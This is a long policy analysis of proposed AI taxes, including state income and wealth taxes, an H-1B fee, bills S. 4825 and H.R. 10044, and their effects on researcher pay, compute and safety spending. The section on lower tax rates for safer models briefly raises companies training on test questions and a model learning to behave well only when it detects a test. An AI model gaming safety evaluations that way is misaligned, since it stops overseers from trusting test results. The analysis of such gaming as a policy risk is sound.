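A tax in Washington State will test these estimates. In November 2026 the state's voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). A Seattle researcher who earns $3 million would owe $198,000, or about 10% of their after-tax income if they would otherwise have kept $1.9 million. Moretti and Wilson's estimate implies that the state would lose about 4% of such researchers each year, though the loss would be smaller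 if other states raised their taxes too. Colorado, Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island adopted higher taxes on incomes above $1 million in 2026.

Other groups respond less than star scientists do. The table gives estimates that Kleven and colleagues collected.

| Group | Place | Increase in their number when they keep 1% more |
|---|---|---|
| Top inventors in their own country | Eight rich countries | 0.03% |
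| Top foreign inventors | Eight rich countries | 1% |
| Top footballers in their own country | Europe | 0.15% |
| Top foreign footballers | Europe | 1% |
| High-earning immigrants | Denmark | 1.6% |
| Inventors in their own state | United States | 0.11% |
| Inventors from other states | United States | 1.23% |
| Millionaires | United States | 0.1% |

The figure for millionaires would imply that Washington loses about 1% of its highly paid researchers in total, instead of 4% a year. AI researchers resemble the millionaires in income and the star scientists in occupation, so the actual loss could be anywhere between these two estimates.

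### California's billionaire tax

In 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. Opponents warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax payments. ABC News reported that 52% of voters rejected the tax. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans the state from taxing people's financial assets in the future. Only another public vote can undo the ban.

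The wealth tax would have applied to founders and investors but to very few researchers. A founder with $2 billion of unsold shares would have owed $100 million without having received any cash. Since the tax never took effect, nobody knows how many billionaires would have left because of it. Leaving during the campaign was a poor way to avoid the tax because, according to the California Budget & Policy Center's *Billionaire Tax Explained*, it would have covered anyone who lived in California at the beginning of 2026, although that rule was likely to face a court challenge.

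On the same day, Californians also voted to keep higher tax rates on incomes above $371,000 indefinitely, which matters more for most researchers. Researchers who already pay these rates will owe no more than before, but they can no longer expect the rates to expire.

Boston tried to use California's proposed wealth tax to attract AI talent. Accounting Today's *Boston seizes on California billionaire tax to lure AI talent* describes mostly meetings and plans. The governor of Massachusetts met Anthropic and the start-up investor Y Combinator in San Francisco, and Y Combinator said it was "investigating" opening an office near MIT. Anthropic had only a small operation in the Boston area, in a shared office building. The proposed tax has since failed.

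The completed moves that Accounting Today describes went in the opposite direction. Half of the 20 most valuable American AI start-ups have a co-founder who attended MIT or Harvard, but none of the 20 is headquartered in Massachusetts. Jesse Zhang, a Harvard graduate, based the AI company Decagon in San Francisco because the community of companies there was more established. Cody Coleman, who studied at MIT, said the Bay Area's researchers made it easier to start Coactive AI.

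People stay in such a cluster because they can change jobs without moving house, and because companies can quickly replace anyone who leaves. A researcher who moves alone to a city with lower taxes loses these advantages. A small tax might therefore cause almost nobody to leave, but a tax large enough to make many people leave at once would also make the cluster less useful to those who stayed.

Taxes probably matter most when a company is choosing where to start. Ryan Durkin, who leads a group that recruits AI companies to Massachusetts, thinks a start-up becomes extremely hard to move once it has ten employees. Massachusetts has its own 4% surtax on incomes above $1 million, but Y Combinator's partner in Boston considers this much more manageable than a tax on unsold shares.

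### The charge for foreign staff

Visa rules can affect foreign researchers more than income taxes do. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B visa, the main American work visa for skilled staff, if the person was living abroad. This adds about 3% to three years' pay for a researcher earning $1 million a year, and 22% for a start-up engineer earning $150,000. Foreign students already in the United States can usually switch to the visa without the charge, which protects an important source of recruits.

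Earlier restrictions on the H-1B visa pushed work abroad. The economist Britta Glennon studied American multinationals after the government sharply cut the number of these visas in 2004, comparing companies that relied on them heavily with companies that did not. She also studied later years when a lottery decided which applications succeeded. Companies that could not get visas hired more people in their foreign offices, particularly in Canada, India and China.

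Much of that work continued outside the United States, so the world lost less than the country did. A charge should push fewer jobs abroad than a fixed limit, because a company that badly wants someone can pay the charge. Google could either pay it or hire the person in London, but a small start-up with no foreign office might do neither.

### When pay falls instead of research

If few people can do a job, and most would still do it for less money, a tax may lower their pay without reducing their number much. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found evidence of this effect in the reverse case, where the government pays for more research. Most research spending goes to salaries, and the number of scientists and engineers responds little to pay. Much of the extra money therefore raised their pay, especially for physicists and aeronautical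 engineers. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how much research the money produced might be 30% to 50% too high.

The higher pay also made research more expensive for companies without government funding. In *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, Postrel quotes Goolsbee's example of government projects that raised the pay of electrical engineers, so computer makers had to pay more for them too. Tax breaks can have the same effect. In *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, Lokshin and Mohnen (2012) studied a Dutch scheme that covers part of research wages and found that a 10% increase in the fraction covered raised research pay by about 2%.

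A tax should have the opposite effect. How far pay would fall depends on how easily people enter or leave the field, which Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025) measured in *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*. They used the market value of patents to represent the reward for working in a research field. When that value rose by 1%, the number of inventors applying for patents in the field rose by only 0.14%, and by 0.07% after 1996.

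Suppose a tax reduces the amount that companies are willing to pay for each researcher by 10%, and that companies hire 1% fewer researchers for each 1% increase in pay. The standard incidence formula then gives these results:

| Extra researchers when pay rises 1% | Fall in pay | Fall in number of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 9.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.14% | 8.8% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 3% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

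Lower pay for researchers protects research less in frontier AI than in Goolsbee's case, because most research spending goes on compute. In the earlier example, the hypothetical developer spent three quarters of its research budget on compute, and the 3% revenue tax cut that budget by 5% at an elasticity of 1. If all developers owe the tax and the 0.14% figure applies, researchers' pay falls by about 4.4% and their number by 0.6%. The developer still uses 5% less compute, so its research falls by about 3.9% instead of 5%.

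Pay could fall by less if researchers had good alternatives. The low figures describe how many people work in a whole research field, not how readily they change employers. If a tax covered only the largest AI developers, researchers could move to start-ups, investment firms or robotics companies, so the developers would have to keep pay high or lose staff. Those who joined AI start-ups would still be doing AI research. But a researcher who earns $2 million at a frontier developer and could earn only $600,000 elsewhere would probably stay after a 10% pay cut.

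The loss of research may also grow with time. The supply of experienced AI researchers is nearly fixed at first, because a student can't become one in a year. If pay stays lower for a decade, though, more students may choose other careers.

A tax on large companies could even help innovation, according to a model by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues. In the model, established companies hire more researchers than they need, to raise pay and make it harder for new rivals to recruit. Taxing the established companies and subsidising the new ones then speeds up progress. The model assumes that newcomers use researchers more efficiently. In frontier AI, a newcomer also needs a lot of compute, so a researcher who leaves a large developer may achieve less at a start-up.

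### Pay in shares under S. 4825

Sanders's bill would affect researchers' pay more than any of the proposed taxes on revenue or compute. Its 50% levy would roughly halve the value of each existing share. For the researcher in the first example, the $700,000 of promised shares would be worth $350,000, and total pay would fall by 35% unless the company increased its awards. None of the migration studies covers a loss this large that depends on where a person works rather than where they live.

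A researcher who already owns shares would lose the same amount whether they stayed or left. But the company delivers promised shares only if the researcher stays. If someone would forfeit $4 million of shares by resigning, a rival has to offer about $4 million to compensate. After the levy, $2 million would be enough. Other frontier developers would have less to offer because their own shares would also have lost value, but an investment firm could offer as much as before. A small AI start-up would also be exempt while it stayed below the bill's threshold, though its shares would be less attractive if staff expected it to grow past that.

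The bill would also make shares a more expensive way to pay staff. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the levy, with the public fund and the other shareholders each owning half. The table compares paying staff $1 billion in shares with paying them the same amount in cash, and leaves out the value of their work. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Public fund | Other shareholders | Staff |
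|---|---|---|---|
| Before the award | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Award in shares | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| Award in cash | 49.5 | 49.5 | 1 |

When the company pays staff in shares, it must issue an equal number to the fund, so the other shareholders bear the whole cost, whereas the fund bears half the cost of cash pay. A company with plenty of cash would therefore have a strong reason to replace shares with cash bonuses. It could not avoid the rule by buying back shares and giving them to staff, because the text published by the U.S. Senate treats shares delivered under a pay award as newly issued. A cash bonus linked to the share price might escape the levy, since the bill defines a corporation's equity as its stock, but the Treasury could write rules to prevent this.

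A loss-making developer could not save money by paying researchers in cash instead of shares if it had to sell new shares to raise the cash, because it would also have to issue matching shares to the fund for that sale. Such developers often use shares to hire researchers they could not otherwise afford, so the levy would make it harder for them to compete with Google for staff.

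## Would companies cut their safety work?

Safety work is research, testing and security meant to prevent AI systems from causing harm. A tax could reduce it by leaving companies short of money, or encourage it by making a lead over rivals less valuable. Nobody appears to have measured either effect in AI. Evidence from mines, factories and airlines suggests that both effects occur, and that a small tax is more likely to harm safety at a company already short of cash.

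### Why a company might cut safety first

Some safety work helps sell the product. A bank won't buy a model that leaks its customers' data, so a developer has a commercial reason to prevent leaks. Other work, such as research on whether a future model might deceive its operators, may never bring in a sale. Its benefits come late, are hard to measure, and go largely to people outside the company. A manager who has to save money this quarter can cut such work without losing a customer.

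To learn how a frontier model behaves, safety researchers have to run it or train variants of it, using chips that could otherwise serve customers or train the next model. A tax on compute would make these experiments more expensive. University researchers who test commercial models usually pay by the token, so a token tax would raise their costs too unless the law exempted them.

Suppose the hypothetical developer with $100 billion of revenue spends $1.2 billion of its $60 billion research budget on safety. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 3% revenue tax that it can't pass on to customers leads it to cut research by $1.5 billion. If it spreads the cut evenly, safety work loses $30 million. If a fifth of the cut comes from safety work, it loses $300 million, a quarter of its budget.

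Cutting safety and capabilities research equally might do little harm, because the company would reach each level of capability slightly later and would have done about as much safety work by then. The danger is that the company would cut mostly safety work to protect the research it needs to keep up with rivals.

### A smaller prize for winning

The opposite argument is that companies neglect safety because finishing first is so valuable. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster.

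A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", but in a commercial race e would mostly reflect the money that only the winner makes.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Lowering its safety a little makes a team more likely to win, which is worth more to it when e is high, but it also adds risk in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The chance is this high because the example lets recklessness affect who wins as much as skill does.

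The model contains no tax, but one is easy to add. If a tax takes a share t of the winner's gain, the gain falls from e to e(1 − t) and the value of winning falls from 1 to 1 − te. The formulas still hold if e is replaced by e(1 − t)/(1 − te). The table gives the resulting chance of disaster for five teams and μ = 1. The 15% column matches the earlier example, in which a 3% revenue tax took 15% of Anthropic's profit.

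| What each team knows | e = 0.5, no tax | e = 0.5, 15% tax | e = 0.5, 50% tax | e = 1, any tax below 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 60% | 56% | 40% | 80% |
| Only its own | 72% | 71% | 64% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 65% | 54% | 83% |

The tax has no effect in the last column, where e = 1. A team there cares only about its own prize, so the tax reduces what it gains by winning and what it loses in a disaster by the same proportion. A tax on the prize therefore makes the race safer only if companies also value something that a disaster would destroy but a rival's victory would not, such as Google's advertising business or the lives of a company's staff.

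A tax might also push weaker teams out of the race. If no team knows anyone's capability, going from five teams to three lowers the chance of disaster in the untaxed example from 60% to 33%. But having fewer teams can also raise the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than recklessness (μ = 5), going from five teams to two raises the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 3%. Only teams with low capability take risks in that case, and one of them is more likely to win when there are fewer competitors.

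A tax that foreign rivals escape could make the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is known, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the runner-up's e. If the leader were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. If an American tax slowed the leader and reduced its lead over an untaxed foreign company to 0.15, that level would fall to 0.3.

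In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety work slows a team down but takes no money. The model therefore can't show whether a company short of cash would cut its safety budget.

### A race that costs money to enter

Research budgets do matter if the race is an all-pay contest, in which every company pays for its research whether or not it wins. Let a company's chance of winning be

a × x / (b + x + y),

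where x is its own spending, y is its rival's, a is the best chance its technology allows, and b measures how hard the problem is. Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, a is 0.8 and b is $20 billion. If the company wants to win above all and will spend up to the point where it expects to break even, it spends $60 billion and has a 60% chance of success. A slightly weaker rival, which could break even only if total spending stayed below $50 billion, doesn't enter.

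A tax on the prize lowers the most that the company can spend:

| Tax on the prize | Research spending | Chance that the company succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 billion | 60% |
| 15% | $48 billion | 56% |
| 50% | $20 billion | 40% |
| 75% or more | None | 0% |

This result depends on the company getting no tax deduction for its research. A revenue tax would slow this race, but a profit tax with full expensing and refunds for losses would not, because the company would still spend $60 billion.

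The result also depends on the leader's goal. A leader that wanted to maximize profit rather than its chance of winning would spend only $20 billion if it were alone. That would leave room for the weaker rival to compete, and the two would end up spending $8.75 billion and $41.25 billion. A leader that is less determined to win can therefore face more competition, though total spending falls.

The companies in this contest never choose how safe to be, so the tax reduces danger only by making powerful AI less likely to exist. A government could instead vary the rate with the safety of the winning system, from nothing for a perfectly safe one to the whole prize for the most dangerous. Companies would then have a reason to build safer systems, if the government could measure safety.

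### Money pressure in other industries

The best evidence that a shortage of cash harms safety comes from workplace injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records for 2002 to 2009 from American workplaces with the accounts of the companies that owned them. When a company's debt relative to its assets rose by one standard deviation, injuries rose by 5.6% the following year.

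Debt and injuries could have a common cause, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three sudden changes in companies' cash. One was a tax holiday that let companies bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Injury rates at companies with such profits fell by about 2.4% compared with similar workplaces. In 2008, when credit became scarce, injury rates rose by about 2.8% at companies with large debts falling due. When oil prices rose, oil producers' workplaces outside the oil business became safer.

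None of these comparisons is conclusive alone. The companies with large debts in 2008 already differed from the others, and the oil comparison covers only 19 companies. But other causes are unlikely to explain all three results.

Airlines show a similar pattern, but it seems to come from small and medium-sized carriers. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. A rise of 7.6 percentage points in an airline's operating margin went with a 7.4% lower accident rate the next year. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own past, so it doesn't simply reflect some managers being good at both profit and safety. At large airlines, profit had no clear effect on accidents.

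A later study of 133 airlines from 1990 to 2007 found a more complicated pattern. Airlines were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. A company just short of its profit target may have the most to gain from cutting corners, and an AI developer listed on the stock market has such a target every quarter.

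*Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (Bradley, Mao and Zhang, 2018) compares workplaces in American states that changed their corporate tax rate with workplaces elsewhere, using 13 tax rises and 20 cuts between 2002 and 2011. Injury rates rose by 6% in the year after a tax rise, and by 9.4% compared with workplaces just across the state border. Tax cuts brought no improvement. The effect was strongest at companies with high marginal tax rates, weak unions or profits that barely met analysts' forecasts. The response is surprisingly large for an average tax rise of only 0.8 percentage points, and 13 tax rises is a small sample.

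These studies provide little evidence on whether a smaller reward gives companies less reason to rush. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the two effects in American metal mines. When the price of a mine's own metal rose, the mine had more money for safety, but it also had more to lose by slowing down. For each 1% rise in price, the mine increased its working hours by 0.33%, injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15%, and inspectors found 0.13% more safety violations.

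A mine's injury rate fell when the price rose for a different metal, produced by another mine with the same owner. The higher price gave the owner more cash to share with the first mine, but created no new incentive to speed up production there.

A 3% revenue tax resembles a 3% fall in metal prices, which on these figures would reduce mine injuries by about 0.45%. The comparison is rough because a tax may last, while metal prices go up and down, which gives a mine a special reason to hurry when they are high. A windfall tax on past profits is more likely than a revenue tax to harm safety, because it takes cash without reducing the reward for working fast.

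The evidence may understate the risk that AI developers would cut safety work. Injured workers can demand compensation or higher pay, and airlines face federal inspections and can lose passengers who worry about safety. A developer whose model helps a stranger commit a crime may bear little of the harm, so it loses less by cutting safety work. But frontier developers with large reserves resemble the large airlines in Rose's study more than the small ones. The risk is greater at a developer that has begun to lose its investors.

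### What developers spend, and what would be worthwhile

No reliable total exists for AI developers' safety spending. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts don't even list research spending separately, let alone safety spending. Outside AI, Cohn and Wardlaw similarly found no systematic estimates of spending on workplace safety, because companies don't generally track it.

The answer also depends on what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. One developer might count only a research team that costs $300 million a year, while another with the same activities might also count security, testing and part of its training, and report $3 billion. A promise to spend a fixed share of the budget on safety means little unless it defines safety spending.

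Companies can also fall short of their safety promises without a tax. In July 2023, OpenAI said that over the next four years it would devote a fifth of the compute it had already secured to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team responsible for this work in May 2024, and Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said it had sometimes struggled to get compute.

*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much spending would be worthwhile for society as a whole. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year.

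In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction at the end of a decade. Safety spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the figure is 8.3%. In most of the cases Jones considered, the best policy is to spend at least 1% of GDP, even when the calculation ignores future generations.

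These figures depend on how much safety the money buys, which nobody knows. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate less than about 15% of the removable risk, the best amount to spend is nothing, given Jones's other assumptions. The model also assumes that money is equally useful however fast it arrives, although a sudden increase in funding would partly go into higher pay for safety researchers.

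*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a pseudonymous forum post written with AI's help, converts 1% of American GDP into roughly $290 billion a year. Three orders of magnitude (OOMs) is a factor of a thousand, so current spending would be below $290 million a year. That figure looks low on any broad definition of safety spending. If Anthropic had devoted just 2% of its compute and infrastructure spending to safety in the first half of 2026, that alone would have been $179 million in six months. But even if actual spending were ten times the post's figure, it would be about 1% of the lowest amount that Jones usually finds worthwhile.

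### Credits and exemptions for safety work

A government could let developers subtract part of their safety spending from an AI tax. Suppose the credit is 20%. If the developer that spends $1.2 billion on safety responds as strongly as the British companies that gained research tax relief, it would spend about 22% more, or an extra $264 million. The credit would cost the government $293 million.

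If the developer also relabels 5% of its other research as safety research, the credit costs another $588 million without funding any more safety work. When Chinese companies could get a tax cut for research, about a quarter of the research they reported was relabelled from other costs. Safety research is harder to distinguish from other AI research than research is from office costs.

A narrower credit would be easier to check. It could cover only payments to independent testers, or only projects whose results the company publishes. Publication would also let rivals use the findings, though some results about dangerous capabilities should stay secret. Testers have a reason to be lenient if they depend on a developer for work, so a public agency should choose the testers.

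Exempting safety work from a compute levy is a more modest remedy. Under the 6.7% levy considered earlier, the exemption would save a company 6.7% of the cost of its safety experiments. The levy would then not discourage those experiments, but the company would have no new reason to run more of them. Companies could also relabel other work as safety work just as easily.

Neither remedy compensates a company for sales lost to a delayed release. Suppose another $10 million of testing would delay a model by a month and lose the company $1 billion in sales. A 20% credit would save it $2 million, which won't change its decision. Credits can protect a research team's budget, but they do little to reduce the pressure to release first that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

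### Lower tax rates for safer models

A lower tax rate for companies that pass safety tests could save them enough to justify a delay. If a company with $100 billion of revenue paid 1% instead of 3%, it would save $2 billion a year, which is more than the hypothetical developer spends on safety.

That sum would also give companies a strong incentive to pass as cheaply as possible. A company that knew the questions could train its model on them, and a model might learn to behave well only when it detects a test. If there were a single pass mark, companies far above it would gain nothing by improving. Faivre and Cen warn that because taxes change behaviour so effectively, a badly designed one invites gaming or burdens the wrong people.

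Secret tests that change every year would make cheating harder. A sliding scale would reward every improvement and make a dispute over a single question worth less than $2 billion. The government could also hold the tax relief for three years and keep it if the model caused serious harm in that time. At a discount rate of 8%, relief of $2 billion would still be worth about $1.6 billion to the company when it passed the tests. The risk of losing the relief would encourage the company to look for dangers the tests missed, but it might also encourage the company to hide incidents.

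The tests are the main obstacle. Faivre and Cen note that many proposals for AI oversight need auditing and measurement methods that are still immature. Until those methods improve, a large tax cut would reward good scores more reliably than safe models.

### Reserving revenue for public safety research

With public research, governments don't have to decide which of a company's activities deserve a tax break. Faivre and Cen point out that governments struggle to compete with companies for AI experts, and public research would also help with that.

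A small tax would raise much more money than companies might cut from their safety work because of it. The 3% tax on the hypothetical developer raises $3 billion a year. Even if the company cut its safety spending by $300 million, a tenth of the revenue would replace it. Salinas's electricity bill already reserves part of its revenue for specific purposes, though safety research is not one of them.

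Public funding wouldn't fully replace the safety work that companies cut. Company researchers can study a model while it is still in training, whereas outsiders usually see it only after release. Public laboratories would also recruit from the same small group of people as the companies, including the companies' own safety teams. And revenue from an AI tax would fall in a slump, when companies would be most likely to cut their safety budgets, so public funding would fall too unless the government had saved some of the revenue from good years.

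Congress could also undo the benefit by cutting other research funding by the same amount.

An AI tax at the rates now under discussion could not pay for safety work on the scale Jones considers worthwhile. A 3% revenue tax would raise $290 billion a year only if annual AI revenue reached almost $10 trillion. A few billion dollars could still pay for many testers, inspectors and chips, and the first spending might be the most useful.

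A tax has a political advantage over most safety rules because, as Faivre and Cen point out, Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. But Senate rules exclude measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so lawmakers could probably use the procedure to tax developers and fund public laboratories, but not to make developers give those laboratories early access to their models.

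## Which exemptions, thresholds and timing rules lower the cost?

Lawmakers can make an AI tax less harmful to research without changing its base by exempting some uses, leaving out small companies, delaying the start, or letting the rate move with the economy. Most of these rules protect start-ups, universities and customers better than they protect research at the frontier developers, which are far above any threshold now under discussion.

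### Research and nonprofit uses

Casar's bill, H.R. 10044, excludes some research and nonprofit uses from its tax, according to PRIA. This helps a university that pays for tokens to test commercial models. But nonprofit status is a poor measure of how much the work benefits others. Many American hospitals are nonprofits, so one could use untaxed AI for billing while a small biotech company paid tax on the AI it used to look for new drugs.

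It is harder to tell whether H.R. 10044 would tax a developer for using its own models to write code and run experiments. It could if the tax covers tokens processed and not just tokens sold. The bill's official title describes a tax on "token usage", which suggests the wider reading. But in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar describes tokens and revenue as two measures of how much AI companies sell, which supports the narrower one.

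Many developers would owe nothing extra, even on the wider reading and with no research exclusion for companies, because a company pays the larger of 2% of token value and 3% of revenue. The table assumes all revenue comes from tokens sold at market price.

| Revenue | Value of tokens used in-house | 2% of all tokens | 3% of revenue | Tax owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $3 billion | $260 million | $300 million | $300 million |
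| $10 billion | $8 billion | $360 million | $300 million | $360 million |
| $100 million | $2 billion | $42 million | $3 million | $42 million |

In-house use adds nothing to the bill until in-house and free use together exceed half of sales. Beyond that point, each extra $1 million of tokens adds $20,000 to the bill. The company in the last row, which does a lot of research and has few customers, would owe 42% of its revenue. Without a research exclusion, the wider reading would therefore be hardest on new laboratories that do not yet sell much.

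Training also processes tokens. Faivre and Cen note that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion of them. At a market price of $5 per million, those tokens would be worth $75 million and the 2% tax would be $1.5 million, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. The tax could be much larger for newer training methods, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones.

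The revenue branch counts some dealings between related companies, so a research laboratory that is a separate subsidiary might trigger the tax when it pays its parent for tokens. Developers could avoid this by merging their laboratories into the parent company, because a department makes no such payment.

A broad research exclusion would prevent most of the tax's harm to innovation, but it would give developers a reason to describe ordinary product work as research. Congress could use the research tax credit's definition of research. Tax inspectors already know how to apply it, though they would have to apply it to millions of automated tasks instead of a few hundred employees.

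### Business customers

Korinek and Lockwood, and Irwin and colleagues, propose exempting business customers from a token tax, which would protect drug developers and other companies that use AI in their own research. But this exemption conflicts with the purpose of Rep. Greg Casar's bill, because companies replace workers with AI they buy as a business input. His bill does nearly the opposite for open-weight models, which his office says it would tax when a company uses them to cut workforce costs.

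That condition would be hard to apply. Suppose an insurer with 100 clerks installs an open-weight model and lays off 40 of them, while a new insurer starts with the same model and 60 clerks. Both do the same work in the same way, but only the first has visibly cut its workforce costs. The rule might help innovation a little by favouring new companies, but it would discourage established ones from adopting better methods.

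A government that exempts businesses also has to identify them. American states usually let a business show the seller a certificate and pay no sales tax. Under a value-added tax, everyone pays first and businesses claim the money back, which makes false claims easier to check. Neither method handles mixed use well, for example when a freelance designer uses a $200 monthly subscription for both client work and holiday planning.

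### Where the threshold falls

A tax with a revenue threshold, such as the one Irwin and colleagues propose, can apply to all of a company's revenue once the company passes the threshold, or only to the revenue above the threshold. The table compares the two for a 3% tax with a threshold of $500 million.

| Revenue | Tax on all revenue | Tax on the excess only |
|---|---|---|
| $499 million | None | None |
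| $501 million | $15.0 million | $0.03 million |
| $588 million | $17.6 million | $2.6 million |
| $1 billion | $30 million | $15 million |
| $100 billion | $3 billion | $2.985 billion |

Under the first version, a company that makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales ends up almost $15 million worse off if its revenue grows from $500 million to $501 million. Its revenue has to reach about $588 million before it is as well off as it was at the threshold. A company that doubles its revenue every year crosses that range in less than three months and has little reason to stay below the threshold, while one that grows by 5% a year needs more than three years.

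Taxing only revenue above the threshold removes the jump in tax when a company crosses it, and costs the government at most $15 million per company. A developer with $100 billion of revenue would still pay 99.5% as much tax. The change wouldn't encourage more research at that developer, because it would still owe 3% on every extra dollar of sales.

The best evidence on how thresholds affect innovation comes from France, where companies with at least 50 employees must set up a works council and follow many other labour rules. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that larger companies are generally more likely to file patents, but the share that do so drops just below 50 employees. When companies' export markets suddenly grew, most patented more, but those just under the threshold responded much less, probably because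 growth would have taken them over it.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen then fitted an economic model to the data. In the model, the French rules work like a tax of about 2.5% on the profits of companies above the limit, and they reduce innovation across the economy by 5% to 6%. Almost all of the lost innovations are minor improvements. A company with 48 employees may decide that a small invention isn't worth the extra rules, but it will still pursue a breakthrough that could help it grow to 500.

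The drop below 50 employees is visible in the data, but the total loss depends on the model's assumptions and on how many companies are near the limit. France has thousands of such companies, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models, and all are far above the thresholds in the American bills. The French result is therefore a warning about AI start-ups, particularly those that make small improvements to other companies' models.

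Sanders's bill, S. 4825, has a much steeper threshold. A company with $199 million of AI receipts owes nothing, but one with $201 million has to give the Treasury half its shares. If the company is worth $4 billion, the extra $2 million of receipts costs its owners about $2 billion. The text published by the U.S. Senate combines the receipts of companies under common control, so the owners could not avoid the levy by splitting the company.

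A start-up's owners might avoid the levy by selling to a large developer that had already paid it. The developer could buy the start-up for cash and merge it into its own business. Because it would issue no new shares, the levy would apparently take nothing from the price the owners received. The threshold could thus encourage promising start-ups to sell themselves to the companies they might otherwise have challenged.

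The bill also uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to decide which models count, and requires the Treasury to adjust it every year as training becomes more efficient. If developers could get the same result with half the computing, the threshold would presumably fall to 5 × 10^24. This stops developers from getting below the threshold through efficiency alone. But the threshold would then represent roughly the same level of capability each year, so more and more ordinary models would cross it as the frontier advanced. Developers could also stay below it by training a small model on a large one's answers, or by giving a small model longer to work on each question.

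### Delays and phase-ins

According to PRIA's summary, H.R. 10044 would not tax companies' transactions until a year after it becomes law. The delay gives companies time to renegotiate contracts they signed without expecting a tax, which matters to a developer such as Anthropic that cannot cancel most of its compute commitments.

Delaying a tax protects research that earns its revenue before the tax starts. Suppose a developer does research this year, releases a model next year and sells it for two years. A tax that starts in one year covers all of those sales, while one that starts in three years covers none. The same three-year delay would do little for a drug company, since its new research may take a decade to produce a sale. AI models go out of date quickly, so a delay of a few years could protect much of the AI research already under way, but not research begun near the end of the delay.

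A delay also gives customers and developers a reason to make deals before the tax starts. Customers could pay in advance for several years of use, and a developer might release a model before it had finished testing it, to sign untaxed contracts. Raising the rate by half a percentage point a year for six years would reduce the rush, because missing any one deadline would cost 0.5% of sales instead of 3%.

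### A rate that rises with unemployment

The rates in H.R. 10044 rise with unemployment, so the tax would raise more when more people needed help and would stay low if AI did not destroy many jobs. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, said it would raise little revenue in that case. That seems wrong for the largest developers, since Anthropic alone would pay about $2 billion a year at the lowest rate, based on its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

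Investors care about the tax rate that will apply when the money comes in. Suppose they see a four in five chance that unemployment stays low and the rate remains at 3%, and a one in five chance that AI replaces many workers, the rate rises to 10%, and AI revenue is five times as large. The probability-weighted average rate is 4.4%. But more than half of the expected revenue comes in the second case, so the tax takes 6.9% of expected revenue. The tax therefore discourages research today almost as much as a fixed 7% tax would, even though the company will probably never pay more than 3%.

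Irwin and colleagues propose phasing in a token tax only once AI profits reach transformative levels. The delay leaves developers with more cash now, which helps those that struggle to raise money. It does much less for a developer whose investors are betting on the success that would trigger the tax.

Unemployment also rises for reasons unrelated to AI. The American unemployment rate reached 10% in 2009 and almost 15% in April 2020. The bill lets the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, which would probably include a pandemic but perhaps not an ordinary recession. In a recession, the tax rate could rise just as developers were losing customers and investors. Congress could avoid this by requiring both high unemployment and fast growth in AI revenue before the tax rate went up.

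### Would investors believe that a levy is one-time?

A levy on wealth that companies have already created seems to do little harm to innovation. OpenAI has already done the research behind its existing models, so taking part of their value would not reduce that research. If everyone were certain that the government would never repeat the levy, future research would also shrink little, apart from projects that companies could no longer afford.

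But the same argument will apply to the next generation of models once developers have built them. Even a government that made its promise sincerely will then have a reason to break it, and investors know this. Economists call such a promise time-inconsistent.

Suppose a project costs $100 million and would produce a business worth $110 million. If investors see a one in five chance that the government will impose a second levy and take half of that business, they expect it to be worth 0.8 × $110 million + 0.2 × $55 million, or $99 million. That is less than the project costs, so they won't pay for it, even if the government never imposes the levy.

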